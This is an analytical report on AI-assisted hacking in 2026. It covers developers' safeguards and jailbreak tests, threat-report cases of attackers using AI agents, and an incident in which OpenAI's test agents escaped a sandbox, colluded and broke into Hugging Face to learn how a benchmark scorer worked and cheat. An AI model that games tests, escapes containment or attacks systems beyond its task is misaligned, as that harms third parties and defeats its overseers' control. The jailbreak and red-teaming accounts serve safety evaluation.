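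Anthropic's system for Fable 5 is similar. A probe reads the activations in all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a language model trained to spot harmful hacking. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and Anthropic tells the user. Anthropic trained the classifiers mostly on long tasks in which the model works as an agent, since these make widespread abuse possible.

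In July Anthropic published the categories that its classifiers use:

| Category | Examples | Treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing a company's defenses by breaking in | Block, until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
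| Benign | Fixing known flaws, investigating an attack | Allow, apart from errors |

The companies also act against accounts. OpenAI may review an account that repeatedly tries to chain exploits together, then restrict or ban it. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can label requests with an identifier for each end user, so OpenAI can act against one user without cutting off the whole business.

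Vetted access instead gives selected users more of the dangerous ability. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organizations that maintain important software, on condition that they use it only for cybersecurity. About 200 organizations had access before Fable 5 came out, according to SC Media. Anthropic monitored their use of the model but did not block it, so safety depended heavily on choosing the right partners.

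OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak Blue, a level of access for verified defenders. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits without it and 92% with it. On simulated attacks of the kind that companies commission against themselves, completion rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced hacking requests, many outside the program's purpose.

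These numbers show that access controls can make a large difference to what a user gets out of the same model, so it matters a lot who holds the account. OpenAI lists the theft of a trusted user's identity among its threats and requires individual members to turn on extra account security. In one case from its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic found that criminals had used a victim's stolen AI credentials for about three weeks.

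### How hard the safeguards are to break

In OpenAI's best-known result, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's cyber jailbreak test (95% confidence interval 88.4 to 94.4%), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol (53.9 to 64.1%). The share of requests that got through fell by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. The confidence intervals are much too far apart for the improvement to be due to chance.

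The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's improvement over earlier models, because OpenAI built the test from prompts that AI attackers had written to defeat those models. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in Astra's training, to limit any advantage Astra had from training against the same attackers. Real attacks should be harder than those in the test, which leaves out the classifiers and account monitoring.

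A refusal rate per attempt is also a poor guide to whether an attacker who keeps trying will succeed. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would get through at least once 59% of the time (1 − 0.915^10). Real attempts are not independent, and a series of them might get the account banned. OpenAI also runs a separate test that Astra passes only if it withstands every attempt in a series, and reports that Astra improved on earlier models on that test too.

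OpenAI also attacked the model and its other safeguards together. One part of this effort used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on A100-class AI chips. No previously reported cyber jailbreak led to a successful exploit on ExploitBench, the test of exploit writing described earlier. But OpenAI's search for new methods found jailbreaks that got help with exploit development, which it then tried to fix. Four outside companies found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak. OpenAI's testers had an advantage because they could read Astra's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies. Still, because OpenAI's own team had found jailbreaks, the outside companies' results can't show that none existed.

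One layer, the model that judges whether an answer is too dangerous, does not seem to have improved. In offline tests, the version used with Astra performed about as well as the one used with GPT-5.5, although Astra is far better at hacking.

Anthropic gave Fable 5's testers tasks that its older Opus models could usually complete, so that a failure would probably be due to the safeguards and not to a lack of skill. An AI attacker that could break tasks into pieces and restart after a block got Fable 5 to complete 5% of the tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7. On ExploitBench, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after 27 turns on average, by which point the model could already have done some of the work.

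People also found it hard to break. Participants in a public contest spent roughly 1,000 hours on about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each for a single fairly simple task. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that works on most or all hacking tasks. But they attacked a version of Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not Fable 5 itself, and could not automate large numbers of attempts. In a private contest on Fable 5, none of the 2,000 submissions succeeded.

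Specialists with more freedom did better. Within hours, the UK's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about attacking systems. About two days later, its testers could sometimes get the model, working as an agent, to take several harmful steps in a row, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete a whole long task. They were still testing when Anthropic released Fable 5. Another group, Trajectory Labs, spent five days adapting a method that had worked on earlier safeguards, and then got a protected version of Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in Firefox.

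Neither company claims that its safeguards are unbreakable. OpenAI expects some universal jailbreaks to exist for any model of this type and aims to make them hard to find. Anthropic expects its classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". That may deter an amateur, but a state group with weeks to work could outlast the classifiers unless Anthropic notices and closes the group's accounts first.

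Fable 5 may have had problems sooner than that. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026) reports that the model returned on 1 July after a 19-day suspension over a jailbreak, and that the US Commerce Department had enforced export controls. If the suspension did last 19 days, it began about three days after the launch. ThreatCluster's summary is automated, so it is a weak source for the cause. Anthropic confirmed in July that it had redeployed the model worldwide.

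In the same July post, Anthropic proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much new ability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to discover. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it reported no evidence of a jailbreak at the top level, "critical", which does not rule out jailbreaks at lower levels.

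These tests have the same weakness as tests of hacking ability, since somebody with better methods may succeed where the evaluators failed. But the control argument can fail faster, because models rarely become much better at hacking suddenly, while one published jailbreak could give everyone access to abilities a model already has.

### "No malicious activity"

The main evidence from real use comes from Anthropic's threat report of September 2026, which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In its investigations of hacking, Anthropic found no malicious activity on any Fable or Mythos model. The attackers it caught used its less capable models, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

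Criminals and spies may not have had time to move their operations to Fable 5. Partners got Mythos Preview in April, but the public had no access to a model of this class until 9 June. If the suspension lasted 19 days, Fable 5 was generally available for about nine weeks before the end of August.

Anthropic can also report only what it finds. GTG-1002 may have worked for nearly two weeks before the company noticed. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI took a week to learn that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was running the models itself, which should have made the break-in easier to notice than an attack by a customer who is hiding it. Skilled attackers who use a model carefully worry defenders most, and they are the least likely to appear in a threat report.

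Attackers may also have had little reason to use Fable 5. Anthropic's tests had shown that Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were many times easier to misuse, and the cases in its September report show that models below the Mythos class were good enough for serious intrusions. Even if the safeguards on Fable 5 work very well, their main effect could be to send attackers to another Claude model.

Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives no uplift in hacking over Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 answers the requests that Fable 5 blocks. This is a good argument that releasing Fable 5 adds little risk, as long as the classifiers reliably catch those requests. It does not show that the remaining risk is low, since that depends on Opus 4.8, which has weaker safeguards. Anthropic no longer cites inability to justify releasing its best model without special safeguards, but it still justifies weaker safeguards on other models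 partly by their weaker hacking skills. For example, it gave Claude Sonnet 5 safeguards like those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8 because, it said, Sonnet 5 is "significantly less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5".

Finally, the developers judge their own safeguards. OpenAI's leadership decided that Astra was safe to release based on an internal advisory group's recommendation and a report that the public has seen only in summary. There is good reason to keep parts of the report private, because attackers could learn from them. The outside testers are useful, but the developers decided what access they had, and OpenAI also set the criteria its testers worked under. None of OpenAI's or Anthropic's published tests measures how often a determined criminal succeeds in ordinary use.

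### The cost to defenders

People who protect computer systems do many of the same things as people who attack them. They look for flaws, write exploits to find out which flaws matter, and break into their own employers' networks. A safeguard that can't distinguish defenders from attackers will block both, and defenders have good reason to complain, since they may have to wait for permission while attackers use other tools.

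The developers largely concede that their safeguards also obstruct legitimate work. OpenAI said before the launch that Astra's safeguards would cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" and might pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it would prefer to allow. It calls these the "safety margin", and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models so that fewer harmful requests would get through. OpenAI also noted that some of GPT-6 Luna's good results on jailbreak tests may come from refusing too much in general.

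They reply that the friction is temporary and that verified defenders can avoid much of it. Anthropic also argues that finding flaws usually helps defenders more than attackers, because somebody can then fix them. In July it was still trying to stop Fable 5 from finding complex flaws that no other widely available model could find. By September it let everyone use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, but still blocked exploit writing. Fable 5.1 also raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but more than Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's large customers can also use Claude Security, a product powered by Mythos 5.1 that scans a company's code and suggests fixes.

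This reply works better for big organizations than for small ones. A software company can join a partner program or buy an enterprise product, while a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may be unable to do either. Individuals can apply for OpenAI's trusted access, but the company is expanding it in phases. Until they are admitted, they can ask Astra to find and fix a flaw, but it will rarely write the exploit that would show how serious the flaw is.

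## What misuse of AI for hacking has been observed since?

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives the broadest picture so far of how attackers use AI. The three researchers, who work at Anthropic, studied 832 accounts that the company banned from Claude for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose these from a larger set of accounts banned that year because they knew enough about what each one had done to classify it.

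They summarized each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. They counted 13,873 instances of 482 techniques, covering all 14 of the catalogue's broad categories.

Most of the attackers used Claude to prepare their attacks. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3%) were used to develop malware, and nearly as many to make malicious files harder to recognize. More than half were also used to get help collecting data from compromised computers, but only 54 (6.5%) were used for lateral movement, or going from one machine to others inside a victim's network. Most of these attackers used Claude more as a programmer than as an agent that carries out the attack, as it did for much of GTG-1002's espionage campaign.

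The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding points for the attacker's profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm. They added the points because multiplying them would give a score of zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim. The score therefore measures how much attention an account deserves and doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed.

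The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is making it easier for attackers to carry out more sophisticated operations. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed, because investigators who see more of an attack have more activity to score.

Another reason for caution is that the techniques changed much less than the scores did. The typical account used 16 techniques in each half of the year. Mapping a victim's user accounts became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while developing tools became 12% less common. These changes are modest, though they fit the shift toward work inside live networks that Guru and colleagues describe. Many accounts may have scored just below the line between low and medium risk, so a slight change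 in what attackers did, or in how much Anthropic could see, could have moved many of them across it. The study also can't support the researchers' statement that the number of attackers using AI is growing, because they selected accounts that they could describe well.

In Anthropic's data, an attacker's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the risk score, with a correlation of 0.28 (1 would be a perfect match). The number of techniques an attacker used was about as weakly related to risk. GTG-1002 got the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts used. It differed from them in having built software that let Claude link the steps together. The weak relationship between skill and risk is the study's most useful result for judging safety cases, because the inability template described earlier sorts attackers by skill and is used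 to test whether a model lifts them to a higher tier.

### Five groups that used Claude

In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic described a few groups in much more depth. All of them used models below the Mythos class.

| Group | Who they were | Targets | What AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian-speaking spies, probably working for the state | More than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Ran phishing campaigns, worked inside victims' networks, rebuilt malware, sorted stolen data | Chose each target and adjusted the workflows |
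| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal extortion group | Software companies and their customers, an airline, an energy company | Searched for leaked credentials, explored networks, extracted data | Set general goals and demanded payment |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | About 50 organizations, including several governments | Looked for new vulnerabilities, wrote and tested exploits, scanned targets | Built the workflows and joined in during intrusions |
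| GTG-50020 | A Russian-speaking criminal actor | Hotel-booking and financial technology companies, then about 30 AI companies | Tested targets and exploited flaws, partly unsupervised | Set the list of targets and sought payment |
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking hacktivist | 42 organizations, including European political parties and media | Helped write exploits and tools, scouted targets, extracted data | Chose the targets and released stolen data |

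Anthropic's evidence on GTG-20006 fits public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. GTG-20006 wanted information about Ukraine's government and about military drones. It took a drone maker's computer vision software, email from at least eight organizations, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology agency in North Africa.

GTG-20006's most worrying use of AI was to maintain its malware. Once security companies can detect a malicious program, the attacker has usually had to spend time and money on a new one. The group had AI agents check whether security products recognized its malware. If they did, other agents modified and rebuilt it until it was no longer detected. Anthropic wrote that capable attackers could now "at least in theory" do this faster than defenders can respond. The caution is appropriate, since the company published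 no timings for either side.

Anthropic's figure of 20 organizations includes every organization that appeared in the group's planning, scouting or live attacks, so the number of successful break-ins was probably lower. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* described the same campaign as having "hit" more than 20.

The ShinyHunters affiliates stand out for their speed. One of them broke into a company that sells online software and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, the affiliate also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organizations. These tokens let an attacker pose as a signed-in user. Anthropic wrote that "AI agents performed nearly all of the work". In another case, the attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about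 three hours.

These operators often didn't understand the networks they were in. They gave Claude a stolen credential and a general goal, and left it to work out where the valuable data was and how to get it. Claude therefore supplied some of the understanding as well as the labor, whereas the people in the GTG-1002 campaign appeared to know what they were doing and used it mostly to save labor.

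GTG-10007 used AI to look for zero-days around the clock. In one month, a workflow aimed at network equipment produced more than a dozen "possible" zero-days, though models often report flaws that don't exist. In a separate effort against a major security product, the group found several previously unknown vulnerabilities and confirmed them in its own laboratory. It also had working exploits for several families of network and security devices, which it tried against government organizations.

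CyberScoop summarized this as two Chinese undergraduates running an exploit foundry. Anthropic did identify two undergraduates among the operators, but they were hardly beginners, since one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. It is also unclear whom they were working for. Anthropic called the operation espionage but did not attribute it to the Chinese government. It wrote that the group's hands-on work was all against victims in China, yet the group also took citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. If both statements are right, the group's automated workflows must have carried out most of the work abroad.

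GTG-50020 started with ordinary extortion, taking about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and seeking between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. It then turned to the AI industry, where it tricked one vendor's automated testing system into handing over the keys that the vendor used to pay for models from several developers. It ran further attacks at the vendor's expense. Over about four days, it tried a similar method on roughly 30 AI companies. Its stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but every attempt to get access failed. Still, the case shows that restricting a model to trusted users makes those users targets.

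The hacktivist, GTG-50029, ran the month-long campaign alone, using stolen AI keys, and got into the internal systems of at least 14 of the 42 organizations. At least four of those break-ins used an exploit that Claude helped write and debug for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software. The hacktivist's agents took about 140,000 records from a platform for managing political campaigns, and the records included people's political opinions. The hacktivist then built an anonymously hosted search engine where anyone could look up, by name, people linked to the targeted political movement.

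### Has the 2025 operating model spread to everyone?

Anthropic concluded that the way GTG-1002 worked in 2025 "has now proliferated across every class of actors we investigated": suspected state groups, financially motivated criminals and politically motivated individuals.

The claim holds up fairly well if taken literally. In each class, Anthropic described at least one attacker who had AI agents scout targets, break in and take data while a person chose the targets and reviewed the results. But the hacking section describes only one hacktivist, and Anthropic said that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it had chosen the most notable and novel ones. So the cases don't show that this way of working is common in any class.

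The study of 832 accounts suggests that handing a whole intrusion to an AI agent was still uncommon up to March 2026. The agent would usually need to move through the victim's network, and only 6.5% of the accounts used Claude for that. The share may have grown since, because the September report mostly covers a later period.

The five groups also relied on AI to different degrees. At GTG-20006, a person made each targeting decision, though some scheduled jobs collected stolen mail and renewed access automatically. At GTG-50014, GTG-50020 and GTG-50029, agents attacked several victims in parallel for hours or days with little supervision. According to Anthropic, a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins. A safety test that measures only whether a model can complete an attack alone would miss this kind of misuse.

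Anthropic also made a bolder claim, that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", but its evidence is weaker. Midnight Blizzard was sophisticated long before it had Claude, and ShinyHunters had already carried out several large data thefts. The strongest support comes from the lone hacktivist and the ShinyHunters affiliates who didn't understand their victims' systems, but it is hard to judge what any of them could have done without AI. The hacktivist wrote custom scanning software and managed a team of agents, which suggests some prior skill, unless Claude made that possible too.

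A better argument for the claim is that, within a year of GTG-1002's campaign, attackers largely no longer had to build their own framework. Anthropic's Jacob Klein said in 2025 that building the framework was the hardest part of GTG-1002's system. It was also the main sign that a skilled, well-funded group was behind the attack. GTG-50020 and GTG-50029 instead used publicly available frameworks such as PentAGI, which provide much of the same software to anyone who downloads them.

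### A zero-day that AI probably helped to create

Google's evidence about attackers differs from Anthropic's. Its Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) monitors misuse of Gemini and also draws on the work of Mandiant, a Google unit that organizations call in after they have been hacked. GTIG can therefore find attacks that used other companies' models, although it usually has to infer what the model did.

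The February 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described attackers using AI to scout targets, deceive people and write malware faster. In the May edition, Google reported that it had for the first time identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop.

The exploit was a script for getting past two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, on a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. An attacker still needed a valid username and password. Criminals planned to use the exploit against a large number of victims. Google told the tool's maintainers about the flaw and thinks it "may have prevented" the attack.

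Google inferred from the script that AI was involved. The script had long, tutorial-style comments, detailed help menus and very tidy formatting, all common in code that language models write. It also listed an official-looking severity score that the model had apparently made up. The score is hard to explain without a model, because a criminal has little reason to invent one for a flaw nobody else knows about.

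The type of flaw was also consistent with a language model having found it. The program's developer had added an exception that contradicted the rule about when to require a second check. Language models are relatively good at finding such contradictions between what code is meant to do and what it does. Conventional tools for finding vulnerabilities look for things like crashes and unsafe handling of input, neither of which occurred in this program.

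Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had supported both the discovery of the flaw and the writing of the exploit, and it did not believe the model was Gemini. The evidence that AI helped write the exploit is much stronger than the evidence that it helped find the flaw. People also find logic errors of this kind, so somebody could have found the flaw by hand and then asked a model to write the script, and the result would look the same. SiliconANGLE later described AI's role in the exploit as "confirmed", a firmer claim than Google made.

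Anthropic's evidence on GTG-10007 is better on this point because the company could see the requests and the model's work. Together, the two cases make it very likely that attackers were using AI to find new vulnerabilities by the summer of 2026. Google's case came earlier, and the attackers in it were closer to using the result on a mass scale.

Google also saw state groups using AI to work on known flaws. APT45, a group linked to North Korea, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze published vulnerabilities and check whether exploits for them worked. Although no single request of that kind gives an attacker a new ability, Google was concerned that the group could build up a collection of working exploits that would be impractical to manage without AI.

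### Attacks without a human in the loop

In September, Google still had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system in the wild, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). Google had found a Chinese group that tried to build one with Gemini but did not succeed.

In one criminal attack, a team of AI agents collected thousands of credentials. The attacker broke into the first organization's cloud systems without their help, then used a programming chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions to assemble the agents. Planning, building and running the campaign took less than six hours. The agents fixed their own technical problems and switched network addresses without an operator.

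It is unclear who ran the campaign. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) attributed it to TeamPCP, a criminal group known for planting malicious code in open-source software. SiliconANGLE attributed it only to a suspected financially motivated attacker and discussed TeamPCP separately.

That same month, Anthropic described GTG-50020's agents attacking live systems without supervision, which sounds like the sort of attack Google had not yet seen. Google may have used a stricter definition, under which a person who draws up the target list still counts as part of the system. It may also not have seen GTG-50020, which was using Claude.

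By then attackers had started using ARTEX, an open-source framework designed for penetration testing, in which companies pay people to attack their systems. At the end of October, Google and Mandiant published advice on defending against ARTEX and similar tools in *ARTEX and Friends* (2026). Two weeks later the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August against organizations in finance, government, healthcare, energy and other sectors.

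On 16 November, Google reported that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities "without a human in the loop for the first time". Its investigators found a system called exploit_agent on an exposed server. When the maintainers of a popular web application publish a fix, the system compares the old and new code, works out what the flaw was, writes an exploit and runs it. It can use several frontier models as well as models running on the attacker's own machines, so no single AI developer could shut it down by closing an account.

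Journalists disagreed about how much this showed. In *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, Otto (2026) wrote that AI had run the whole attack, with no human "at any stage of the intrusion". In *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, Markovic (2026) made the narrower claim that at least one operation no longer needed a person to turn a new fix into a working attack.

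Markovic's version fits the published evidence better. The passage from Google that both journalists quote is about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which is only the first part of an intrusion. For later stages, the server held scripts for tasks such as guessing passwords and keeping access to hacked websites. It also held data stolen from victims, so somebody had broken into real organizations, but the data alone doesn't show that exploit_agent did it. A comment in one file called the system a "pilot". Somebody also had to set it up, and that person was apparently interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

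In the spring, Claude Mythos Preview did well at a similar task on ExploitBench. Its target there was a browser engine, which is probably harder to attack than most web applications. By autumn, attackers had a system that did the same kind of work on real targets. Organizations that take weeks to install fixes now have much less time to do so than they used to.

Google wrote that the attackers' tools "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. That is consistent with Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra was barely better than its predecessor at avoiding detection. Many attempts to write exploits with AI fail completely. After the maintainers of the programming language PHP fixed two serious flaws on 21 October, people published hundreds of supposed exploits within days. Most did not work, and Google thought AI had probably written them.

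### OpenAI and Microsoft saw less

Microsoft (2026) was more restrained in April, writing that attackers had embedded AI in how they plan and sustain attacks, but that there was "typically a human-in-the-loop" and no fully autonomous AI was running campaigns. A month earlier, it had observed that most malicious use of AI involved producing text, code or media, such as phishing messages. This agrees with the pattern in Anthropic's 832 accounts. It also doesn't contradict Google's November report, because models were improving so quickly that misuse could have changed a lot in the seven months between April and November.

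OpenAI's public reports have focused less on hacking. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, cover scams, covert influence operations and the targeting of individuals, but none covers breaking into a network. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described one Russian and one Iranian influence operation.

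OpenAI's published cases may understate how much hackers use ChatGPT, because the company chooses which cases to publish and the people who write its reports may specialize in influence operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also notes that attackers may use different models at different points in their work. Fixed Intel, a website that reposts security news, mentions a campaign reported by Amazon in which an attacker used several AI services and breached more than 600 firewalls. A developer would have seen only part of that campaign in its own logs, and perhaps nothing that looked like an attack.

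### What threat reports cannot show

If a developer says its model cannot do something, one well-documented case of the model doing it shows that the developer was wrong, even if the case was unusual. Threat reports are a reasonably good source of such cases because the companies look for the most advanced misuse they can find. They are much worse evidence of how common such misuse is or how fast it is growing.

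Nobody knows how common the use of AI for hacking is, because nobody knows how many attackers there are, how many use AI or how many of those the companies catch. Companies publish their most dramatic cases, which makes AI-run attacks look more common than they are, but the most careful attackers are the hardest to catch, which makes such attacks look less common. A rise in reported cases may mean more attacks, better detection or more people assigned to write reports.

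Each company also sees a different part of an attack. Anthropic can read what an attacker asks Claude to do, but it often has to infer what happened in the victim's network. Google's investigators can examine the victim's systems or an attacker's server, but they have to guess which steps a model performed. Neither company sees much when attackers run models themselves. Google suspects that a group linked to China has installed open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, inside cloud systems it had broken into, where no AI developer monitors them.

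Some of the September cases are easier to check than GTG-1002 was. Security researchers criticized Anthropic in 2025 for publishing no indicators of compromise. In September 2026 it published them for several groups, including GTG-20006. In July, Microsoft had already described that group's method of attacking guests through hotel Wi-Fi. Google's account of ARTEX also has some support from the FBI.

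This kind of confirmation is much better evidence of the attacks than of the AI's role in them. A hotel company can check whether a particular server contacted its network, but not whether an agent or a person gave the command. When Anthropic writes that AI did "nearly all of the work" in a breach, outsiders still have to take its word, as they did with the 80 to 90% figure in 2025. Some details come from the criminals, who have reasons to exaggerate. The ShinyHunters affiliates, for instance, claimed they could control electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, and Anthropic reported this only as a claim.

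The reports also lack a comparison with the same attackers working without AI, which Anthropic cannot observe. Anthropic judges uplift by how much faster, more widely and more deeply attackers can work with AI. The stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and phishing in its cases were all common before language models. A criminal who used Claude to empty a database in three hours might otherwise have taken three days or given up.

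The companies that write these reports also sell defenses against the attacks they describe. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), published the same day Google announced the first exploitation without a human in the loop, opened with the claim that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived" and promoted the company's AI Threat Defense service. This commercial interest is a reason to rely more on what Google's investigators found on the server than on the company's claim about a new era, but it is not a reason to dismiss the server as evidence.

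## Has a model broken into real systems without a malicious user?

Yes, AI agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI was running the agents to measure how well its models could hack, and they left the test environment. No criminal or spy was directing them.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The test was ExploitGym, the benchmark described earlier in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working exploit. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks and switched off the classifiers that block such work in its products. To contain them, it relied on a sandbox with no direct internet access.

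The agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in a server that supplied them with software packages. They then entered Hugging Face's systems using credentials they found exposed online and flaws in the company's software. OpenAI wrote in its August technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets. They took full control of at least one machine, obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

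Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the attacker had tampered with public models or datasets. The company had recognized the attacker as an autonomous AI system but did not know whose model it used, and had reported the break-in to law enforcement.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI's staff to agents misusing the package server, but they let the test continue |
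| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over the server, and shuts it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests with a rebuilt server |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on the 13th |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July | An alert tells OpenAI that agents are attacking its own research systems |
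| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

This case is much better documented than the espionage campaign of 2025. The victim described the attack before anyone knew that OpenAI was responsible, and OpenAI had records of what the agents did and let outsiders read many of them. Some people still dismissed the story as marketing. The programmer Simon Willison replied that they would now have to believe that Hugging Face was part of the conspiracy too (Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*).

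### A model rated High took part

Two OpenAI models were involved. One was an internal research model, never meant for release, that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and work with other agents. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that OpenAI had rated High rather than Critical for hacking ability.

Sol played a small part. The main outside account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), was written by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. It estimates that about 700 agents joined the attack, and that Sol powered roughly 5% of them and the internal model the rest. One Sol agent reproduced an exploit that another agent had already used. It ran code on a Hugging Face production system and obtained temporary credentials, but the system denied its attempts to go further. Other Sol agents read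 small amounts of private data.

The incident shows that a model below OpenAI's Critical level can do part of a real intrusion into a technology company, even when nobody has ordered one. It doesn't show that Sol could have planned and carried out the intrusion alone, or that OpenAI should have rated it Critical.

The internal model came closer to OpenAI's description of Critical, which includes carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. OpenAI called the environments the agents attacked "hardened", though an attacker who finds valid credentials online has avoided some of the defenses. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package server. METR thought the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. If so, testing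 each agent separately can understate what many copies of a model can do together.

### Why the agents attacked

In July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the solutions to the test. METR found that they did so mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. However, they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check whether they had obtained the answer in the permitted way. OpenAI was not running that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without breaking into anything.

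METR's account is probably more accurate about motive, because its researchers had about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. But the records were so long that the researchers relied heavily on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read them. They warned that it made errors and might have described the agents too charitably. In both accounts, the agents were trying to cheat on a test.

Many of the tasks may have been impossible to complete honestly. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded the internal model during training for getting around restrictions, and that the model did so more often as training went on.

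The agents' instructions told them to use only one specified flaw, and METR found that they recognized the attack on Hugging Face as outside their task and unethical. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it anyway. Their reasoning showed a general inclination to help their "peers" and a belief that the group's research on cheating would be useful.

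### Why this was not misuse

Misuse requires a person who uses the model for a harmful purpose. OpenAI's staff asked the agents to write exploits, but only against test programs inside OpenAI's own environment. The staff made serious mistakes, such as letting the test continue after the alert on 27 June, but they did not want anyone to attack Hugging Face.

Many of the safeguards described earlier assume that dangerous requests come from malicious users. Two of them, vetting users and closing accounts, would not have helped here. OpenAI relied on a control argument, that the sandbox would contain the models whatever they did, but the sandbox failed. The models were not trustworthy enough to keep to their task once they could leave the sandbox.

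An inability argument, if true, would have covered this case, because a model that can't hack can't do so by accident. Goemans and colleagues built their template around human attackers, so a developer who uses it must now also consider what the model might do when nobody has asked it to attack.

The test was very different from ordinary use. Besides removing safeguards, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once, let many of them run for days, and gave some far more computing power than its products allow. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how often a customer's agent would attack someone unprompted. It is stronger evidence about hacking ability, because removing safeguards doesn't give a model skills it lacks.

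### Would OpenAI's usual safeguards have stopped it?

In August, OpenAI called the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization. It concluded that organizations should no longer assume that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction. It also claimed that the safeguards on its products would have recognized the behavior as unsafe, and gave three reasons.

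Its classifiers would have flagged the models' high-risk answers on ExploitGym. This is believable but not very informative, because the benchmark consists of requests for exploits, which the classifiers are built to block. An agent that starts with an innocent task is harder to catch. In May, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet, could not open the files it needed, and tried unsuccessfully to break through the package server to reach them. A classifier that checked only the original request would not have flagged it.

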